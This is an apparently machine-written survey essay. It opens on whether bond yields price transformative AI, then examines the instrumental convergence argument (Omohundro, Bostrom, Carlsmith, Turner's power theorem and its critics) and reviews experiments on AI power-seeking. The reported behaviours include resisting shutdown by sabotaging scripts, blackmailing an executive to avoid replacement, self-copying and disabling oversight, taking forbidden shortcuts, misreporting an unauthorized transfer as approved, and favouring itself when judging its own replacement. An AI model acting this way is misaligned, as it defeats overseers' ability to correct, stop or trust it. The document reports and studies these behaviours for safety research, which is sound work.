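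Two episodes in the autumn gave conflicting evidence about whether AI moves bond yields. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes how the ordinary 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% on October 15, although two inflation reports that day should have pushed it up. Three weeks later, investors sold AI stocks because they worried that governments would restrict data centers, but long-term yields hardly moved. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) takes this as evidence that government deficits, not AI, explain the rise in yields. Neither episode is strong evidence, because other news moves bond prices every week.

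Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, reduced that problem by averaging over many events. In the July 2026 version, they tracked US yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. They compared these moves with those around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for the number of bonds, the probability of a move as extreme by chance was about 4% within 15 trading days of a release and 13% within 30, so the evidence for the longer window is much weaker.

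The declines in yields were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. This is surprising because, on the simple rule, such news should raise yields. Read literally, the drop means that an average release made investors expect about 0.05 points less growth a year, or lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose when companies released models that anyone can download.

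Other economists have proposed ways for good news about AI to lower yields. In one model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households own different assets, and growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi give two possible explanations. If AI mainly enriches people who own shares, those who depend on bonds may expect to be poorer and save more. Alternatively, faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also warns against reading the drop in yields as pessimism about growth.

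Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates wonderful new goods, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich people become, so they would still want to save. Chow and colleagues accept that this could break the link between growth and interest rates.

New goods would not break the link between extinction risk and real interest rates, because nobody can use them after dying. In all the models that Chow and colleagues considered, a higher risk of death raises the real interest rate. However, fear of an AI disaster that left most people alive but poorer would lower the yield on safe bonds, because they would be more valuable after such a disaster. If investors feared both kinds of disaster, the opposing effects could leave yields almost unchanged.

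### What a quiet market can rule out

If real rates fell back to 2% and stayed there, that would be good evidence that few investors with money to lend were confident of explosive growth or extinction within the life of the bonds. Halperin called the test a "gut check" for growth of 10% or 30% and thought it would be hard to detect even 5% growth, which would be astounding by recent standards. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years adds less to the 30-year yield than the 10-year yield gained in 2026, and economists disagree about what caused that gain.

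Markets are also poorly suited to pricing this risk. If investors underestimate a company's profits, someone who knows better can make money by buying the shares. Someone who correctly expects extinction can borrow and spend the money, or bet that bond prices will fall, but the bet pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to collect. If they never do, the person who was right makes nothing from it and has no way to push the price toward the correct level.

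Low interest rates would be the weakest evidence about the forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is conditional and has no date. Rates would stay low if investors thought superintelligence was fifty years away or expected governments to ban it, and Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about what would happen if somebody built it. Forecasters on both sides also looked for evidence that might change minds about the danger, and found that near-term economic effects would change few.

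Forecasts with dates are easier to test against market prices. Anyone certain of the scenario that Alexander coauthored, in which an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, should see little value in a bond that repays in 2036. Yet investors still lend to the US government for ten years at a real return of under 3%. Few of them can be expecting that scenario, although they could all be wrong.

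## The instrumental convergence argument, premise by premise

Bond yields depend on what investors expect from AI. Predicting how AI systems themselves will behave requires returning to Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasons for expecting them to seek power.

Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics that any system that pursues a goal rationally will tend to adopt four further aims. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) lists them as becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from changes, gaining resources, and avoiding shutdown or destruction. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. Keeping the same goals is the least obvious of these. If someone changed an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible into one that wants as few as possible, the world would probably end up with fewer paperclips, so the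 original AI has a reason to resist the change.

Later writers often group all these aims under power, because each adds to an agent's ability to bring things about.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers that many agents will pursue these aims from the fact that the aims would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds a stronger one that the argument for catastrophe needs:

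- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because most people don't want to.

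The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a complete argument for catastrophe around power-seeking in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
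4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Someone who gave each of the six premises 80% would put the probability that all of them are true at only 26%.

Instrumental convergence mainly supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an AI no reason to want power. The degree of misalignment matters too. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned under the usual definitions, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity.

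### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. They used a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of an agent making a series of choices. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and picks an action. The current state and the action determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward, counting a reward *k* steps away as *γᵏ* times its value. The discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1, and an agent with *γ* near 1 cares a lot about the distant future.

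For each reward function *R*, let *V*(*s*) be the most discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from state *s*. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average of this amount over many possible reward functions, after leaving out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and rescaling:

power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

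Their example can be described as a robot in a hallway. It can shut itself down permanently, enter the room on the left, or enter the room on the right. Once in a room, it can't leave. Each room has two spots. The robot can stay at either spot in the right room, but at only one in the left room, where it has to move off the other after each visit. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the robot tries only to maximize its long-run average reward.

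| Choice | Power | Chance that it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left room | 0.58 | 29% |
| Right room | 0.67 | 47% |

A single random reward averages one half, and the better of two averages two thirds. The left room falls in between because the robot can use one of its spots only half the time. Shutdown is best for about a quarter of reward functions, so staying on is best for most of them, even though none includes a term for survival.

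The theorem holds however the rewards are drawn, although the percentages change. If a reward function makes shutdown better than the right room, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one spot in that room makes the room better. This swap pairs each reward function that favors shutdown with a different one that favors the room, so at least as many favor the room as favor shutdown. The same swap doesn't always turn a function that favors the room into one that favors shutdown, because the room's other spot may still be better than shutdown.

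To define "most" in the theorem, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, and count each version once. Suppose one state is worth 1 and the other seven are worth 0. If the valuable state is shutdown, the robot should shut down. If it is one of the four spots in the rooms, the robot should stay on. If it is the hallway or one of the two entrances, the choice makes no difference in the long run. Staying on is therefore better in four versions and shutting down in one.

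The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the robot cares only about the next step, shutdown and the two entrances each have the best reward a third of the time. A longer horizon lowers the chance that shutdown is best from 33% to 24%, and a larger world would lower it much further. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's post explaining the theorem, gives an example from tic-tac-toe. If the final positions have random rewards, one move that keeps the game going is best for half of all goals, while each of five moves that end it is best for a tenth.

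### What the vote leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, rather than giving every permutation an equal chance. They also noted that the theorem covers only agents that act optimally in small worlds they can fully observe, though they expected the main conclusions to hold more widely.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimal choice and found similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-making, as long as the decision-maker is *retargetable*. Roughly, this means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Their result answers the objection that real systems are not perfect optimizers, but the objection that training doesn't pick goals at random remains.

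In May 2023, Turner added a note to the post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner now thinks the post gives an extremely unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In the theorem, the reward function is the agent's goal, but a trained model may pursue its reward, something that correlated with reward during training, or no single goal. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the systems that training would produce.

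### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad objects that the theorem addresses the wrong premise. It gives agents a reason to avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this. A defender can reply that an AI nobody can switch off is dangerous even if it is only trying to finish its task, because people lose their main way of correcting any other fault it has. This is a good reason to care about shutdown, but it doesn't explain why the AI would have another fault.

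Thorstad also changes the example by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and only one state in the world is valuable, Dreamland wins the vote by 100 to 4. Either engineers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. In the second case, it was a mistake to draw conclusions from shutdown being a single state.

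The best reply is that people will train AIs to care about things outside Dreamland, such as working software or company profits, which counting sheep can't provide. That seems right for most commercial systems. However, the conclusion then depends on what training leads a system to value, and counting states gives it little support.

Thorstad's remaining objection is about motives. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make them a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that would make them a criminal. Yet nobody concludes that the person was lucky not to be a criminal. Similarly, Thorstad thinks a superintelligence with reasonably good training would learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down, however many permutations of its values would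 reverse that ranking.

This objection shows that a probability can't be inferred from a count of permutations. But it assumes, contrary to Carlsmith's third premise, that training teaches values about as reliably as a decent upbringing does. As evidence, Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but much weaker evidence of what a model will do when it has tools, a difficult task and a harmful shortcut.

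### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts much of what Bostrom assumes but reaches a weaker conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random and can concern anything that happens, including how it spends its time. A Sia that loves calculating digits of π might not want to stop to seize the world's computers. Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one option as the other in any one-off decision between two. Gallow also distinguishes between whether something is useful to have and whether it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but not worth the time it would take to earn.

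Some biases remain. For example, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are certain. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it is seldom extreme, and an act with a certain result is more often the best or the worst option.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. Keeping them allows two outcomes and changing them allows one. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, though Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

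Finally, Sia favors choices that allow more choices later. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that favoring such choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Playing leads to more possible plans, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull the trigger. In a later online comment, Gallow added that two of the biases conflict. More plans begin by gaining power, but those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow doesn't know which bias is stronger.

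Tarsney offers a partial defense in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), measuring an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* (lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the possibilities in every direction, practically any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually qualifies, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being destroyed.

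Such clear cases are rare, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto, which rules out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely, or a boost, which makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to avoid it with the veto, but has only a 92% chance of avoiding it with the boost. An agent that wants just one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it with the veto and a 25% chance with the boost. Neither option gives more power in general, because which one is better depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose if we know nothing about their goals.

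The problem nearly disappears for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, because it could then get almost any outcome it wanted. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and tells us relatively little about agents in a world where many others are powerful too. Even then, one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. If each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

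Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both find some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, and both show that catastrophe doesn't follow just from assuming that an AI's goals are random. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be enough to worry about, but doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals. The most useful evidence would therefore come from the goals and choices of trained systems.

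### What each step implies about weaker systems

Instrumental reasoning should affect a system's behavior only if the system has a goal that extends beyond the next few steps, as the robot in the hallway shows. The system must also be able to plan, and know enough about its situation to see that someone might switch it off or that a password would help. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this awareness as a precondition of Carlsmith's argument, which it describes as some systems knowing that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. Chin adds that the system needs access to tools.

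The system also needs a real opportunity. Suppose it values its present prospects at *s*, its prospects with more power at *v*, and its prospects after a failed attempt at *f*. If it has no objection to power-seeking as such, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than

(*s* − *f*)/(*v* − *f*).

If success is worth 0.9, failure is worth 0 and the present is worth 0.5, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 56%. If cooperating with people already gives it 0.8, the threshold rises to 89%. A small grab can be worthwhile at much worse odds, because the system loses less if it fails. If success would raise its prospects from 0.5 to 0.6 and failure would lower them to 0.45, the threshold is 33%.

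The thesis therefore implies that even systems that could never take over the world would try to get extra computing time, wider access or freedom from a monitor before they try anything larger. They would do so more often when it is easy and takes few resources. The implications differ from step to step.

| Claim | What it implies about weaker systems | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Power helps with many goals | Extra time, access and resources raise success on many unrelated tasks | The tasks leave room for improvement |
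| Many agents pursue power | Systems with unrelated goals take more than their tasks call for, and do so more often as they look further ahead and plan better | A lasting goal, planning, awareness and an opportunity |
| Alignment is difficult | Training against power-seeking in some situations fails to prevent it in others | New situations where power would help |
| Agents pursue power to a catastrophic degree | Systems take more when more is available, and keep going when this seriously harms people | As for pursuing power, plus a conflict with people's interests |
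| Power-seeking grows until humanity loses control | Nothing definite, unless the loss is gradual | Systems that can defeat people's attempts to stop them |
| The loss is a catastrophe | Nothing | None before the final stage |

The top row is a poor test, because skeptics also expect resources to be useful. The same weakness applies to Carlsmith's premises that powerful agents will be possible and that people will want to build them.

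The claim that many agents pursue power is much easier to test, but researchers have to rule out other explanations. A model might grab passwords because training rewarded it for doing so, or because it is imitating stories about rogue robots. To check, researchers could give a system the same task twice and change only whether the password helps. If the system is reasoning from its goal, it should take the password only when it helps. If it is acting out of habit or playing a role, its behavior should depend less on whether the password helps. Researchers could also vary the length of the task, the odds of success and the penalty for failure, and see whether the behavior changes in the directions the threshold implies.

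If AI systems became better planners with longer-lasting goals and still took no more than they needed, even when they could easily take more, that would be evidence against instrumental convergence. The evidence would be weaker if developers had trained them heavily not to take more, but the success of that training would then be evidence against the claim that alignment is difficult.

To test whether agents would go as far as catastrophe, researchers would have to measure how much harm a system will do to gain power. They could hold the benefit of extra power constant and increase the harm to people. A system like Thorstad, who likes money but doesn't rob banks, should stop early. If most systems stop at minor harms, people have less reason to expect them to sacrifice humanity. But near-absolute power would be a larger reward than any test could offer, and nobody can extrapolate safely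 across that gap, so this step remains partly a claim about the final stage.

### Should human-level systems already be trying to take over?

Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts plots by present AIs, while S.K. replies that no present AI has anything to gain from one. The threshold supports S.K.'s reply if systems know how weak they are. But systems make many mistakes, so critics argue that the theory predicts some will overestimate their chances and try anyway. If a system did this in one of every ten million tasks and people gave it a billion tasks a year, it would attempt a takeover about a hundred times a year. Critics also think the theory implies that researchers who look inside the models would find them considering takeover and rejecting it as unrealistic.

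This is a fair inference if present systems have lasting goals and regularly look for the best way to achieve them. A proponent can deny that they do, because most tasks last minutes or hours, and taking over the world would not help a system whose only goal is to fix a bug. Some proponents say that current models lack strong, consistent preferences about the future, and that much more capable ones will have them or act as if they did. That explains why there are no takeover attempts, but it also commits those proponents to predicting that agents should become more inclined to seek power as companies train them to pursue goals over weeks or months.

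Critics often compare AI models to office workers, who make many mistakes but rarely plot to take over the country. Office workers may hold back because they know they would fail, or because seizing power isn't part of the role they have learned. If the second explanation is right, a far more capable AI trained for the same role might just do office work better and faster. Researchers can test the two explanations by giving a model a simulated company, varying how easily it could take control, and seeing whether it does. If only weakness was holding the model back, it should take control more often as its odds of success improve, unless it recognizes the test and hides its aims.

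## What tests and incidents show about power-seeking in AI systems

In 2008 Omohundro predicted that a sufficiently capable chess robot would act to stay switched on, because it couldn't play otherwise. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, put language models in a similar position. A model had to solve a series of math problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the machine down. It could run the command anyway, or tamper with the script and finish the problems.

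Chin reports that in Palisade's early trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's later tests of thirteen models. With no instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

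The instruction's position seems to matter as well as its wording. Chin reports that Grok 4 resisted about 90% of the time even under a strong instruction. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication whose author noticed that the models Palisade tested resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) than when it was in the user's message.

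### Survival or an unclear instruction?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and used a stricter standard than Palisade. They counted any response other than going straight on to the shutdown as a failure, even if the model only looked at some files first.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
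|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the math problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The clarified instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini. BlueDot's replication found the same for o4-mini, which resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with Google DeepMind's.

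If the models had been trying to survive, the threat of replacement should have made them resist more. They stopped resisting once their task was done or no longer mattered, as expected of models trying only to finish it. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it often interpreted the shutdown message as a puzzle. In a third of the failures without advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, this rose to 89% of failures. One investigator compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway.

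A survival drive could still have a small effect. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, according to Chin. A model that complies 1,000 times in a row could still resist up to about 0.3% of the time. These tests therefore can't rule out the very rare attempts that critics think the theory implies.

A reader objected that the behavior Google DeepMind describes is instrumental convergence, because an AI that blocks its own shutdown to finish some math problems is reasoning like Omohundro's robot, whose only goal is to play chess. The reader thinks the results with clarified instructions show that today's models put following instructions ahead of finishing tasks, and that long training on difficult tasks could reverse this. One of the investigators replied that a goal a user types in is very different from a goal a model has in every situation.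 The investigator thinks people can avoid the worst dangers fairly easily if they can set an AI's goals in plain language and add that obeying them always comes first. The reader thinks people can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

Omohundro did predict that AI systems would resist being shut down. But nearly anyone who knows that companies train models to finish tasks would expect some interference with a shutdown that gets in the way, so Palisade's results hardly favor either side. It would be more informative to learn whether plain instructions will still prevent interference by systems with longer tasks and more to gain. Thorstad adds that no model in the test had to cause serious harm to keep running, which makes the results weak evidence about what an AI would do if shutdown were the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

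### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) involved serious harm, though only to fictional people. Chin describes how researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

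The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. Claude blackmailed the executive much more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. We would not expect this if the models were simply playing along with a story in which the affair was an obvious cue, as the artificial setup might suggest. A model that has learned to behave well when it suspects a test would show this pattern, and if that is the explanation, good results in such tests are less reassuring.

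Apollo Research ran a related test on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When researchers gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would be replaced, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs. In a separate set of runs, it tried to disable the system monitoring it about 5% of the time. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable oversight in less than 1% of runs. Apollo presented this as a test of o1's capabilities rather than its normal behavior.

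According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs had cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that its newest models scored at or near zero on the original test. The drop gives some support to the idea that models learned to blackmail from other stories, though the training may also have taught them better values.

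The same report and a later update describe four other kinds of misbehavior, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin infers that fixing one behavior leaves the underlying motive in place. But helping with fraud doesn't obviously keep an AI running or give it more power, so these cases may not share a motive. A better test of Anthropic's fix would put the new models in unfamiliar situations where blackmail or something like it would help them.

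In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), some models also acted to prevent the shutdown of other AIs, a behavior the researchers called peer preservation. Instrumental convergence gives an AI no general reason to save another AI whose goals may conflict with its own. The researchers suggested that the models may be copying patterns in human writing, in which people protect loved ones and sometimes strangers.

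### A warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares tests like these with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she made the signs for "water" and "bird", and many people took this as an invented phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange over and over, which suggested that he had learned to keep signing until someone fed him.

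Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, don't define clearly what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human motives. In one test, for example, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", so a model that broke the rules might only have been following instructions.

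Models may still scheme even if the critique is right, and Summerfield and colleagues say they want better tests because the danger may be real. The shutdown experiments show why the critique is useful. Adding a few sentences to the instructions raised Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100%, and without that control, the results would have seemed to show a strong survival drive.

### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

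In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems by giving agents realistic computer work without urging them to succeed no matter what. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud-computing credits or disabling a system that was about to end a training run. They tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and changed one feature of the situation at a time. Each count below is out of 210 runs.

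| Situation | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| The same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| The same, with an existential framing as well | 3 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is good evidence that the agents took shortcuts because the shortcuts helped, not merely from habit. The rise from 4 to 37 shows that some would also break a rule when they couldn't finish otherwise. Both results fit instrumental reasoning, but they don't show a wish for power beyond the task. In 74 of the 83 cases that held up on closer reading, the agent had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users' interests.

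Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro together produced 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each. In one task, the approved ways of saving money fell 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. Such large differences between capable models are easier to explain if developers can train this tendency away, at least for situations like these, than if every capable agent has it regardless of training.

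The agents mentioned being in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, although they may have suspected it more often without writing it down. Some also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorized transfer as approved by the finance department. This could be deliberate deception or a habit of writing reports that score well.

### When a model judges its own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler form of self-preservation in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it, and asked whether to switch. The replacement was always slightly better on average. The model judged each case twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. Its *self-preservation rate* is the share of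 cases in which it chose to keep the current system when it had that system's role, but chose to switch when it had the replacement's.

Across 1,000 cases, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. The rate was 78% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering, 61% for GPT-5.2, 20% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that chose at random would score 25%, but it would choose against its own interest just as often, which the tested models hardly ever did.

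Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same cases as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates, votes cast as the candidate mostly matched the outsider votes, while votes cast as the system in use did not. This suggests that most of the inconsistency came from models voting against their own replacement. But the bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better. For gaps that small, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mostly favored the system in use when it judged as an outsider, so more of the inconsistency came from the candidate voting for its own installation.

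The models may have been arguing for whichever side the researchers assigned them. Nothing would have happened to the model after either vote. But this doesn't easily explain why, when researchers explicitly told a Qwen model to accept replacement, it still voted inconsistently in 32% of cases, down from 77%. Some models also kept the old system when it was known to produce insecure code.

Reasoning made the bias weaker. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 42% when it could reason before answering, and the rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. If the bias came from reasoning that survival is useful, more reasoning should have strengthened it. The reasoning models may have detected the test, though. Telling a Qwen model that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33% to 20% if it reasoned first and made almost no difference if it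 didn't.

In a version of the test that used real model names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, as a replacement in 89% of trials, but it accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had better scores, in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including models with lower scores. A low self-preservation rate can therefore reflect excessive deference as well as good judgment.

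### Before and after reinforcement learning

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues designed InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 questions, to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The questions cover six behaviors, including models evading shutdown, copying themselves and pretending to be aligned. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used the questions to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers had published copies from many stages, so the researchers could compare the model before, during and after it was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

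After the model had learned only to imitate examples, 25% of its answers showed instrumental behavior. The share rose to 38% after it also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model of the same family, the share fell from 36% after the imitation stage to 22% at the end.

A theory that training for results steadily increases power-seeking would not predict this decline. But the developers rewarded the model for solving problems in areas such as math and coding, where taking resources or avoiding shutdown would seldom help, so the theory's proponents need not expect much increase from this training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks in a realistic company setting would be a better test.

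The measurement also has problems. Alparslan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and a second AI judge agreed with it only 69% of the time on average and 55% at the peak. The questions can also invite bad behavior. One asks how the model would handle climate skeptics at a conference, including any steps that people "may not immediately notice". The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so part of the decline may come from late versions being cut off before they reached a decision.

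### Are abler models more coherent?

The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI pursuing its goals consistently, since an AI whose goals keep changing is unlikely to take over the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are consistent. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of wording.

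From the answers they estimated an average value *μ* and a spread *σ* for every event. The model should then prefer *x* to *y* with probability

Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in value into a probability between 0 and 1. The better this formula predicts the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

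Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This supports Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that capable systems would choose this way, but not the claim that they will want power over people. More capable models disliked coercive power more, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power was no stronger. But they were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, as Bostrom's list would suggest.

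Those results come from answers to questions, and a model might act differently. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option they had rated highest a little over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar values, and attributed this to overlapping training data. Coherent preferences could therefore come from consistently imitating some kind of person rather than from the model's own reasoning.

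Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts. *Bias* is the consistent part, as when a clock always runs ten minutes fast, and *variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define

error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance).

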